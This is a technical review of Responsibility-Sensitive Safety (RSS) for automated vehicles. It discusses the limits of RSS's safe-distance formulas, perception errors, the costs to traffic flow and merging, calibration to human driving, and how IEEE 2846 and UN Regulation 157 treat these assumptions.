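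Measuring the road surface in advance doesn't fully solve this. A weather service can supply average conditions over a kilometre of road, but stopping distance depends on the strip under each tyre during the few seconds of braking. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking hard on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. Conditions can also change after braking begins.

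Their most extreme case is a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other, unable to stop. The following car has left a large gap, but it reaches the ice halfway down and slides as well. The front car then slides backwards and the two collide at the bottom. Leaving a kilometre between cars might guard against this, but other drivers wouldn't tolerate it on a warm summer day.

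The response time also depends on the car, and it can change during a journey. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* considers cars that send some of their computing to a server over a wireless link, which makes them slower to react. In the motorway example, an extra half-second would add 32 metres to the safe distance. The proposed system lets a car use the server while the gap is safe for the longer response time. If the gap is too short for that but still leaves time to switch back to the car's own computer, the situation is "guarded" and the car prepares to switch. If that time runs out, the car switches back and makes its proper response.

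### A collision before either car has stopped

Koopman and colleagues also found cases that the formula misses because it compares only where the two cars stop. *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, by Althoff and Lösch, gives the numbers for one. The front car starts 20 metres ahead at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². The rear car starts at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s² after one second. The table gives their positions, measured from where the rear car started.

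| Time | Front of rear car | Back of front car | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 1 s | 30 m | 38.5 m | 8.5 m |
| 2 s | 55 m | 54 m | −1 m |
| 3 s | 70 m | 66.5 m | −3.5 m |
| 4 s | 75 m (stopped) | 76 m | 1 m |
| 6.7 s | 75 m | 86.7 m (stopped) | 11.7 m |

Real cars would have collided at about 1.85 seconds, with the rear car still moving 7 m/s (25 km/h) faster than the front one. At two seconds, the equations put the rear car a metre inside the front one. The stopping positions alone look safe because they leave almost 12 metres to spare.

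The 2017 proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. This excludes values such as a b_min of 10 m/s² and a b_max of 3 m/s², for which the RSS formula would give a safe gap of just 8.3 metres. The limits engineers choose must meet this condition, but the actual braking of the two cars need not. If b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s², the proof still covers a front car that brakes at only 3 m/s², because gentler braking leaves that car further ahead at every moment.

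The assumption fails when engineers fit the limits to particular vehicles. If a self-driving car with excellent brakes is following a heavily loaded lorry, they might use b_min = 10 and b_max = 3 to justify a short gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest some tailoring of this kind, with a higher b_min for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than typical human drivers, and different values for wet or icy roads. Althoff and Lösch prove that comparing stopping positions is enough if both cars brake equally hard.

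Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for a rear car that can brake harder than the front one and is still travelling faster when its response time ends. In that case the gap is smallest when the two speeds become equal. Let w be the difference in speed at the end of the response time, (v_r + a_acc ρ) − (v_f − b_max ρ). Their equations simplify to:

d = (v_r − v_f) ρ + ½ (a_acc + b_max) ρ² + w² / (2 (b_min − b_max))

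The first two terms give how much the gap shrinks during the response time, and the last gives how much it shrinks from then until the speeds match. The rear car must keep this distance or the original one, whichever is longer. In the example, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres and then by another 12.1, so the rear car needs 23.6 metres and has only 20.

### Dividing the operational design domain

A single set of limits that covered both icy hills and dry motorways would make a car impractically cautious. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small regions called micro-ODDs, such as one for dry, flat roads and another for icy hills, each with its own limits. RSS then gives a safe distance for the worst case within each region.

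They illustrate this with two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a response time of half a second. These are some of the distances they calculate, in metres:

| Hardest braking by the front car | Rear car can brake at 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.4–0.5 g | 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 | 25.7 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| 1 g or more | 727.2 | 131.9 | 102.2 | 72.4 |

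The bottom row sets no upper limit on the front car's braking, so its distances assume that car stops instantly. The 5.2-metre entry comes from the revised formula. The original formula gives zero there, which would let the cars drive bumper to bumper.

The car has to work out which region it is in and switch when conditions change. It can act on expectations as well as direct measurements. When the temperature is near freezing, it could switch to a region that allows for ice before it reaches a bridge. If a ball rolled into the street, it would allow for a child running after it. It could also use messages from other vehicles to choose a region without having to trust them completely. If conditions fall outside every region, the car would usually stop.

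Splitting a region is worthwhile only if it shortens the gap in a common situation and the car can distinguish the new regions, which might require testing its brakes from time to time. Engineers could begin with very cautious regions, perhaps keeping the car below 20 km/h, and add less restrictive ones as they validate them. They can also test each region's worst case on a track.

Koopman and colleagues' proposal keeps the proof and moves the uncertainty into the choice of region. They decided against putting probability distributions into the RSS equations because they thought this would lose much of the benefit of having a proof. But a car that believes it is on a dry road may keep a gap of 40 metres when it needs 695 because of ice under its own tyres. The proof for dry roads is still valid, but it doesn't apply to that car. How often a car would choose the wrong region is a statistical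 question, and Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

### Errors in what the car perceives

Even good sensors occasionally produce a run of bad readings. Koopman and colleagues argue that taking more readings can't always make such runs rare enough, because a car has to react quickly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge a sensing system by its effect on the car's decisions. Their planner gives each possible action a score, Q, for how well it would serve the journey. Let s be the true state of the road, ŝ the sensed state, and π the rule by which the planner picks its best-scoring action. The sensing system is "probably approximately correct", a term borrowed from learning theory, if

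Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. In other words, the action the car picks from what it senses is usually almost as good as the one it would have picked with perfect information.

Under this definition, errors of the same size can count very differently. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s senses a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead, but gets its position wrong by 5 metres, an error of under 3.5%. An error along the road hardly matters, but a sideways error may determine whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's lane, where the car must start braking at 3 m/s², or at the roadside, where it needn't. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure positions relative to the lanes.

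The definition covers only comfort. For safety, they distinguish a miss, where the car fails to recognise a dangerous situation, from a ghost, where it perceives a danger that isn't there and may brake hard in front of another car. Against both they rely on redundant, independent sensing subsystems that vote. They expect ordinary measurement errors to matter little, because a car driving comfortably stays well outside the safe distance. But that margin has to be substantial, because they consider a 10% error realistic for distant objects, which is almost 12 metres at a distance of 116 metres. In the motorway example, that removes about as much room as the front car braking at 10 m/s² instead of 8.

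Later researchers have tried to include perception errors in the safety proof. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* describes the basic method, which is to assume a maximum difference between the true and perceived positions and derive an extra margin from it. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates this method for controllers in general.

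Their worked example is a system that keeps a pool between 30°C and 40°C with a thermometer that can be wrong by 3 degrees. If the thermometer reads 29°C when the water is at 32°C, the original controller may heat the water by 11 degrees, to 43°C. The corrected controller allows for every temperature from 26°C to 32°C, so it heats the water by 4 to 8 degrees. If the error could exceed 5 degrees, no amount of heating or cooling would be safe for every possible temperature, and the developers would need a better sensor or a looser safety requirement.

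A margin of this kind can't protect a car that doesn't detect the vehicle ahead at all. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, in which the perception software missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for 38 frames. Braking to avoid that vehicle would have taken at least 10 m/s², the highest value on the scale, though a gentle lane change would have been enough. In the same recording, a false detection that lasted 24 frames would have required braking of only about 1.5 m/s², but this needless braking would have slowed the car by a total of 17.5 m/s.

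Salay and colleagues developed a version of RSS for uncertain perception, called PURSS. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that PURSS compares the actions RSS would allow given what the car perceives with those it would allow given an accurate reference. If RSS would allow an action based on the car's perception but forbid it based on the reference, the perception error is a potential safety risk. This comparison separates dangerous errors from harmless ones, but it requires a reference, which a car on the road doesn't have.

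Two other approaches work while the car is driving. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) limits the probability that the true safe distance is longer than the one the car keeps. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the car acts as if it were in the riskiest situation consistent with its sensor readings. This is proven safe only if the perception system's errors stay within a stated contract. Both approaches are more realistic than assuming perfect measurements, but someone still has to show that the probabilities are accurate, or that the contract holds, for a trained network on real roads.

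### Misread priorities and other people's behaviour

The rules may not prevent a crash if a car is wrong about who has right of way. Suppose a self-driving car mistakes a red light for a green one. It believes it has priority, so it approaches the junction without being ready to stop. The driver on the other road has a green light and expects the self-driving car to stop. Both cars are therefore following the rule for the car with priority. If one enters the junction, the other must still brake if it has room to stop, but by then it may be too close.

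Other drivers can also create a dangerous situation faster than the self-driving car can leave it. If someone cuts in a few metres ahead, the gap is unsafe from the start, and the proof no longer guarantees the self-driving car can stop in time. On an icy hill, the car in front may slide backwards. Koopman and colleagues note that the RSS formula for oncoming traffic generally covers this case, but that formula assumes both cars can brake.

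### Avoiding blame and avoiding a crash

A car can follow every RSS rule, with every sensor working, and still hit someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light at a crossing while a car approaches on green. Because the car has priority, it doesn't have to slow down. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS.

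Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. With a response time of half a second, the car covers 7 metres before it brakes. Even if it then brakes at 8 m/s², it reaches her at about 30 km/h. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), it would have stopped nearly 4 metres short of her. A careful driver might have slowed down if she was looking at her phone. A self-driving car's planner could do the same, but RSS wouldn't require it.

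Hasuo sees a clear boundary of responsibility as a benefit in its own right, because manufacturers currently face liabilities they can't predict. It would help manufacturers, but the pedestrian cares about not being hit, and proving that the car was blameless doesn't show how often such crashes would happen.

### The case for stated assumptions

Defenders of RSS can reply that every driving system depends on assumptions like these. A trained network that follows at 40 metres also relies on the car ahead not stopping dead, even if nobody has written down how hard that car may brake. RSS makes the limit explicit, so engineers can test it, regulators can change it, and investigators can check after a crash whether the front car exceeded it. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to help set the values. Hasuo adds that the proof remains valid even if new evidence about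 brakes or sensors shows that the rule doesn't apply in some situations.

The reply is convincing about braking, which engineers can measure directly. It is weaker for perception, where a contract may be clear but still very hard to verify for every kind of weather, road and object. Measurements also yield frequencies, so if one front car in a million brakes harder than b_max, the proof covers only the rest. The self-driving car's overall safety then depends partly on statistics again, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had hoped to rely on less. These statistics are easier to collect than those on fatal crashes, which are very rare. The traffic recordings that Althoff and Lösch used include 6,101 vehicles on US Highway 101 in 45 minutes, although few drivers brake as hard as they can in ordinary traffic.

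## What the safe-distance rules cost, measured against human driving

The motorway example required a gap of 116 metres at 108 km/h, almost twice what the two-second rule gives. Keeping that much room may mean that fewer cars fit in each lane. The car may also have to wait a long time for a gap it can merge into, and it may brake for a car that cuts in when a human driver would do little more than ease off the accelerator.

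### How the distance changes with the parameters

The numbers in the motorway example are the default values in Intel's open-source RSS library. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the library's documentation, calls them "only suggestions". The braking rates, 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one, come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. The library sets the response time at one second for the self-driving car and two seconds for other vehicles, because they may have human drivers.

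The table shows the safe distance when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s.

| Change from the defaults | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 m | 3.9 s |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 85 m | 2.8 s |
| Response time of 2 s, as for a human driver | 182 m | 6.1 s |
| Rear car doesn't accelerate during its response time | 86 m | 2.9 s |
| Front car may brake at 12 m/s² | 135 m | 4.5 s |
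| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 46 m | 1.5 s |

Halving the response time shortens the required gap by 31 metres. About half of that is distance the car would have covered before braking, and most of the rest comes from starting to brake at a lower speed. Assuming that both cars brake at 8 m/s² shortens the gap by 70 metres, but the proper response would then require the rear car to brake at 8 m/s² whenever the gap became unsafe, which amounts to an emergency stop.

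Intel warns that if the braking rates assumed for the front and rear cars are too far apart, a car using RSS will drive too defensively to take part in dense traffic. Lowering the front car's rate to narrow the gap is hard to justify, because modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a system that generates dangerous test scenarios, uses RSS as its starting point but describes the distances as "intentionally conservative."

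The assumption that the rear car might accelerate before it responds matters most at city speeds. At 50 km/h with a two-second response time, the safe distance is 40 metres if the rear car holds its speed, but about 80 metres if it might accelerate at 4 m/s². German drivers commonly leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which would be 25 metres at this speed. Intel suggests that the formula could at least assume that cars don't accelerate past the speed limit.

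Intel also considered letting a car keep the shorter distance when its planned motion includes no acceleration, but decided against it. The software would have to account for every unplanned acceleration, such as rolling down a slope. And if regulators adopted the formula, the car would have to keep the full distance regardless of its planned motion.

### How closely people follow

Althoff and Lösch tested the common objection that a car keeping a safe distance wouldn't fit into real traffic. They used the US Highway 101 recordings mentioned earlier and recordings of 2,442 vehicles on a US boulevard. They treated each vehicle as an automated one that drove as its human driver had, but with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds instead of 2. Then they counted how often the gap was shorter than the safe distance, leaving out gaps more than five times that distance.

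With the human reaction time, 51.6% of observations on the boulevard and 61.0% on the highway were unsafe. With the automated reaction time, the figures fell to 3.3% and 1.1%. Reaction times of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds gave similar results. Althoff and Lösch concluded that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still harmonise with traffic.

This conclusion doesn't hold for RSS with the default values. Althoff and Lösch's formula assumes that both cars brake at 8 m/s² and that the rear car holds its speed until it brakes. If the cars are travelling at the same speed, their braking distances cancel out, leaving only the distance the rear car covers while reacting. At 30 m/s, that is 9 metres. With the same reaction time but the library's other defaults, RSS would require 73 metres. Althoff and Lösch also assumed that the automated car tracks every vehicle around it without further delay.

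Le Vine, Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle automation and freeway ‘pipeline’ capacity*, used the same highway recordings to show how much the braking assumption matters. They excluded lorries and motorcycles, then calculated how often drivers followed too closely to stop in time if both cars braked at 8.6 m/s², and how often if the rear car braked at only 5 m/s².

| Rear driver's response time | Too close if both brake equally | Too close if the rear car brakes less hard |
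|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 s | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 s | 13.9% | 33.7% |
| 1.75 s | 49.3% | 63.5% |

With a half-second response time, assuming weaker braking by the rear car makes the unsafe share eight times as large. The library's defaults would raise it further, because they assume that the rear car brakes even more gently and accelerates during the response time.

German recordings give a more direct comparison with RSS. Ahn and Kim, in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a network to predict vehicles' speeds, extracted the relationships it had learned between pairs of vehicles, and searched for a simple formula that described them. With speeds in km/h and a for the rear car's acceleration, the result was:

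d = (v_r² + v_f + a + v_r) / (2 v_f)

When both cars hold the same speed, the formula the network learned simplifies to half the speed plus one metre, which is close to the German rule of thumb.

When Ahn and Kim applied both formulas to the recordings, RSS required 10 to 30 metres more than drivers left, and their own formula required up to 10 metres more. But they used a less strict version of RSS, with a maximum braking rate of 4.9 m/s². The library's defaults would have exceeded the drivers' gaps by much more, since at 120 km/h they would require 135 metres, compared with 71 for the version Ahn and Kim used.

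Drivers come closer to meeting simpler rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured drivers against a three-second version of the German safety-distance rule and found that they departed from it by around 10% on average.

### How many cars fit in a lane

The number of cars a lane can carry per hour depends on their speed and the length of road each one takes up, which is its own length plus the gap in front. Le Vine and colleagues calculated this capacity for automated cars obeying an American common-law rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see is clear. Their formula for following another car is essentially the RSS formula, except that the car doesn't accelerate during the response time. They assumed a response time of 0.4 seconds and braking rates of 5 and 8.6 m/s².

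At 113 km/h (70 mph), a lane of cars following the safe-distance rules would carry 1,893 cars an hour. That is more than the 1,400 given for human drivers at that speed in the standard US highway manual, but less than the 2,470 given by a widely used simulation model of human driving.

The library's defaults do worse than either, giving a gap of about 123 metres and a flow of around 870 cars an hour in the same calculation. Slowing down to 43 km/h would raise the flow to its peak of only about 1,065 cars an hour, while the manual gives human drivers a peak of 2,400 at 85 km/h. If every car kept the default distance, a busy motorway would need more than twice as many lanes to carry its peak traffic.

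Harder braking by the rear car would recover the capacity but would be harder on its passengers. Le Vine and colleagues estimate that a lane could carry 4,108 automated cars an hour at 113 km/h if the cars braked as hard as physically possible when necessary. Each car would then have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the car in front whenever that car made an emergency stop. But the estimate uses the variation in 34 test stops by one model of car on dry roads, so it leaves out differences in brakes and tyres between cars. If cars never braked harder than a high-speed train, they would need so much room that the lane would carry only 132 an hour.

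Under a stricter reading of the common-law rule, a car must also be able to stop for a stationary object hidden by the car in front. Even with the rear car braking at 8.6 m/s², this would reduce capacity at 113 km/h to 1,501. RSS avoids most of this reduction by assuming that the car in front has also kept a safe distance.

Simulations of traffic flow give similar results. Ahn and Kim's review describes a motorway simulation by Mattas and colleagues (2019), in which RSS made adaptive cruise control safer but could reduce the flow of traffic. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (November 2026) reports simulations in which a larger share of automated cars reduced flow at low speeds but increased it at medium and high speeds. When those cars drove in clusters, the road's capacity rose, but once traffic exceeded that capacity, flow dropped more sharply and slow-moving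 waves spread backwards along the road. The automated cars in that study weren't following RSS, so the gains can't be attributed to the rules.

### Merging and cut-ins

Merging is harder than following because the car needs a safe distance both ahead and behind. Under the second RSS rule, it must leave enough room for the driver behind, and the library's assumed response time for that driver is two seconds. If all three cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the merging car needs 116 metres in front and 182 metres behind. Including its own length, it needs a gap of about 300 metres.

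The difference from human driving is also large in slow traffic. Le Vine and colleagues measured the gaps that drivers moved into on US Highway 101. At average speeds of 29 to 42 km/h, the gaps averaged between 33 and 46 metres. At 40 km/h, the library's defaults would require about 100 metres. A car using those defaults would have to pass up most of these gaps or rely on another driver to make room.

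RSS's limits on sideways motion slow the car down further. Intel considers two cars, each 2 metres wide, driving side by side in the middle of 3-metre lanes. Each car is half a metre from the lane line, and this gap must count as safe under RSS or the cars could never pass each other. If the limits on sideways acceleration and braking were equal, they would have to be below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would take almost 8 seconds. Intel therefore chose 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking. With those values, a car takes about six seconds to cross a 3-metre lane and stop moving sideways.

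Junctions without traffic lights create similar delays. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) points out that RSS cars don't learn each other's intentions in advance, although the order in which cars pass through a junction largely determines how long they wait. The paper used simulations to compare the average delay and throughput of RSS, a right-of-way strategy, and a strategy in which cars cooperate. It found that the right-of-way strategy balanced safety and efficiency.

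Other drivers may also move into a long gap. The self-driving car then has to fall back, which opens another gap for the next driver. Althoff and Lösch thought this unlikely for their automated cars because the safe distance they calculated was short. Le Vine and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for speeds up to 40 km/h, at which their cars would leave less than 15 metres. The library's defaults would leave 32 metres at 40 km/h, close to the smallest of the average gaps that drivers on the highway moved into.

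Some cut-ins will happen whatever the self-driving car does. In Althoff and Lösch's recordings, many drivers moved into gaps that were already unsafe. The gap behind the merging vehicle was unsafe for a human driver just after 48.3% of merges on the boulevard and 78.6% on the highway. For a car that reacted in 0.3 seconds, the figures were 10.6% and 14.1%. Even under very favourable assumptions, about one merge in eight would leave a self-driving car too close to the merging vehicle through no fault of its own.

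Assisted lane changes also sometimes leave too little room. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) measured them on open roads and found that some started closer to the vehicle in the target lane than a UN regulation allows. In one case, the driver behind had to brake hard. The study adds that even gentle braking caused by a short lane change disturbs the flow of traffic. Waiting for a longer gap avoids this disturbance, so hesitation in merging also has a benefit.

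### Braking when a human driver would not

When another car cuts in too close, the default RSS rules require the self-driving car to brake at 4 m/s² or harder after its response time. Most drivers rarely brake that hard. Le Vine and colleagues report data from a US project that recorded 5.4 million trips using equipment fitted to the cars of 3,645 drivers. In about four trips out of five, the driver never braked harder than 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s².

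Althoff and Lösch thought it unreasonable to brake fully after a reckless cut-in just to restore the safe distance at once. A car can sometimes avoid hard braking by slowing gently as soon as it notices another vehicle starting to merge, but it will then also slow for some drivers who change their minds.

*Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests the effect on safety using 200 cut-ins from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded people driving in everyday traffic. In each cut-in, the cars came within three seconds of colliding at their current speeds. The simulations replaced the human driver with adaptive cruise control, with and without RSS. On average, cruise control with RSS increased the time to collision by 2.86 seconds compared with the human drivers, and by 0.94 seconds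 compared with cruise control alone. Because every case was dangerous, these results can't show how often RSS would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

For *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) extracted 5,923 normal episodes of one car following another and 223 near-crashes. They also tested a less cautious version of RSS, which replaces the maximum acceleration in the formula with the car's own acceleration a moment earlier and adds a minimum gap for stationary cars. They built both versions into two standard driving controllers.

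The modified version drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and kept shorter gaps. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80% of the near-crashes. With one controller, the modified version raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds in most of these near-crashes. In the motorway example, the modification would shorten the required gap by about 30 metres for a car holding its speed. The modification is much the same shortcut that Intel rejected, and the proof still holds only if the car accelerates no harder during its response time than the modified formula assumes.

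Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) found a similar benefit in simulations where the front car suddenly braked. When RSS took the following car's intentions into account, that car followed more efficiently and remained about as safe in most of the risky scenarios. The Shanghai results and these simulations suggest that part of the lost efficiency comes from keeping extra distance in case the following car accelerates, even when that car could rule this out.

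Mobileye's answer to the braking problem was to brake earlier and more gently. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) proposed a version of RSS for cars with human drivers, called automatic preventive braking. Existing emergency braking starts only when a crash is about two seconds away or less. The new system would start braking as soon as the gap became unsafe, and increase the force gradually. They estimated that this could prevent roughly 99% of rear-end crashes. Preventing other kinds of crash would take a second stage, with cameras all around the car and a detailed map. They also argued that the system would not reduce the amount of traffic a road can carry, whereas lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens journeys by 66%.

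The proposal's throughput claim is based on reasoning, without traffic measurements or simulations. The claim is doubtful because the proposal's own formula requires a larger gap when braking is gentler. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a rear car that builds up to 4 m/s² of braking over one second needs a gap of 71 metres. If it takes four seconds to build up, it needs 114 metres. Drivers in dense traffic follow much more closely than that, so the system would often slow them down. The proposal lets drivers switch the system off, which would restore the flow but remove the protection.

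Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Developing an improved automatic preventive braking system*, tested preventive braking on near-crashes from the Shanghai recordings. The original system was less safe than emergency braking. After they added a response time, a safety buffer and a minimum following distance, it prevented a crash in every case. The improved system braked at up to 6.7 m/s², compared with 8.1 m/s² for two emergency braking systems that didn't prevent every crash. It was less cautious than standard RSS but slightly more cautious than emergency braking.

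### Fitting the rules to human driving

An obvious remedy for such cautious defaults is to set the parameters from recorded driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for this and tests it on data from Los Angeles. The method searches for parameter values using both safe and dangerous episodes and checks each kind against the other, so it doesn't need a large collection of crashes. IAM, an Arizona research group whose members include Mobileye, has a related project to find representative values in existing US driving data.

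*SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of other vehicles, uses data to estimate acceleration and braking limits for different kinds of scene. It uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on motorways. With the library's other values, that would reduce the 116-metre gap to 103 metres.

Some of this fitting is necessary because RSS makes assumptions about what other drivers will do, and recordings are the best way to find out how hard they brake or how quickly they respond. In the US trip data, about 4% of trips included braking harder than 4.9 m/s², the limit that Ahn and Kim used. Only about 0.2% included braking harder than 7.8 m/s², which is close to the library's default of 8. Most of those stops would not have caused a crash, because a following car would also have had to be close behind and slow to brake. But the figures show how often the proof's assumption about the front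 car would fail, and how much coverage is lost when the gap is shortened.

Copying the gaps that people leave is much harder to defend. Ahn and Kim regard their formula as safe because it fits recordings that contain no accidents. But the front drivers in such recordings rarely brake as hard as possible, so we can't tell whether the gaps would have been long enough if they had. The formula includes neither a response time nor a braking rate, so it can't guarantee safety in a sudden stop. If half the drivers in a data set follow too closely, a rule fitted to their gaps will classify tailgating as safe.

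Short gaps do cause crashes, and UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, a study by the German insurers' accident research group, began partly because such crashes were increasing. Companies also have a legal reason not to imitate human drivers. Le Vine and colleagues point out that a driver's decision to follow closely leaves little evidence, while a manufacturer's software would be evidence that somebody had chosen the gap.

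With a shorter safe distance, the rules cover fewer of the situations that the original assumptions describe, so they shouldn't be called a proof against collisions under those assumptions. One can still reasonably argue for accepting some risk, because a self-driving car needn't be safer than people in every respect and a rule nobody else follows will only make it a nuisance.

A better way to shorten the gap is to change only what the self-driving car controls. If it responds within half a second and can guarantee that it won't accelerate in that time, it needs a gap of 71 metres at 30 m/s, even with the default braking rates. At 113 km/h, a lane of such cars would carry about 1,360 an hour, close to the highway manual's 1,400 for human drivers, though the peak flow would still be lower than with human drivers. Merging would remain difficult. The car would still need 182 metres behind it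 at 30 m/s, because its faster response doesn't shorten the reaction time of the driver it pulls in front of.

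## Who decides how cautious the rules should be

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to help choose the values in the RSS formulas, but regulators have set very few of them. In January 2022, slides on a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022) listed just two such assumptions in regulation. A UN rule treated any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency, and a German rule let a self-driving car assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². Using the German figure instead of the Intel library's default of 8 m/s² would lengthen the safe distance in the motorway example from 116 to 127 metres.

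### A standard without numbers

The draft became IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on what a self-driving car's safety model must assume about other road users. It covers common situations, such as following another car or approaching a junction with hidden traffic, and lists the quantities that need a limit in each. When the self-driving car is following another, the model must assume a maximum for how hard the car in front brakes. If there is also a car behind, the model must assume how fast that car might accelerate, how gently it might brake and how long it might take to respond. RSS uses the same quantities, but the standard also applies to other models.

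In the slides, every limit is a symbol without a value, and the suggested test methods have no pass or fail criteria. One company could assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s², and another 12 m/s². With the library's other defaults, the first company's car would stay 97 metres behind it at 108 km/h and the second's 135 metres, and both companies would have considered the required assumption.

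The standard calls for limits on "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the slides define as technically possible with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition doesn't specify how rare an event must be before a car may ignore it. The working group reviewed 30 documents for realistic values and found a wide range. Pedestrians at one type of crossing averaged 1.5 m/s, while the highest speed listed for someone running into a junction was 12.4 m/s.

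IEEE's entry for the 2022 standard now lists an amendment that adds lane changes and more types of road user, and a separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to choose values. Perception errors remain outside the standard's scope, according to the working group's page (IEEE, *WG*). IEEE listed eight voting companies in May 2026, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but not Mobileye (IEEE, 2026). Regulators occasionally attend as observers.

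### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to regulate a self-driving car's safety. A regulator could set an overall target, such as a maximum number of deaths, and leave the manufacturer to show that its car meets it. It could set a target for a fixed list of traffic scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs. It could define the situations in which the car must avoid a crash. Or it could dictate how the car drives, as it would by making RSS compulsory. Mattas and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, warn that arbitrary rules of this last kind could force manufacturers into worse designs.

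UN Regulation 157 mainly defines situations in which the car must avoid a crash. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways and similar roads. The original 2021 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows up to 130 km/h and lets suitably equipped cars change lanes. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

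The regulation does set some distances, and they are much shorter than those RSS requires with the library's defaults. At 60 km/h, a car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the one in front, compared with 52 metres under RSS. Above 60 km/h, national rules set the following distance. A car that changes lanes at 108 km/h in front of another at the same speed must leave 30 metres between them, compared with 182 metres under RSS.

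The shorter following distance can still prevent a crash because the car may brake hard. If both cars are travelling at 60 km/h and the rear car starts braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds, it needs a gap of only about 15 metres, even if the car in front brakes at 10 m/s².

For cut-ins, the regulation uses a formula based on the time to collision at the cars' current speeds. If v is the difference in speed, the car must avoid a collision whenever

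time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane line. The first term comes from the distance needed to remove the speed difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before braking. The rule assumes that the merging car holds its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

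In the earlier cut-in example, with the cars travelling at 30 and 25 m/s, the formula gives 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 metres. The regulation requires the car to avoid a collision if the gap is longer than that. This sets a minimum standard for the car's braking, whereas RSS sets the distance the car must keep, which is 133 metres at these speeds.

### Simulating a competent and careful driver

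In other situations, the regulation counts a crash as preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided it. An annex provides two simulated drivers as guidance.

Performance model 1 describes a driver who reacts to emergencies. The driver notices a cut-in when the other car's centre strays more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then increases deceleration to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

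Performance model 2 is the fuzzy safety model, which Mattas and colleagues designed to represent a driver who anticipates trouble. It first checks whether the other car is on course to cross its path. If so, it compares the gap with two distances. The longer one is

d_safe = v_r τ + v_r² / (2 b_comf) − v_f² / (2 b_max) + 2 m

where τ is the response time and b_comf is a comfortable braking rate. This closely resembles the RSS formula, but leaves out any acceleration during the response time. The shorter distance replaces comfortable braking with the hardest the car can manage and drops the 2-metre margin. As the gap shrinks from the longer distance to the shorter one, braking rises from zero to the comfortable rate. A separate calculation, based on the difference in speed, calls for harder braking when a collision is close.

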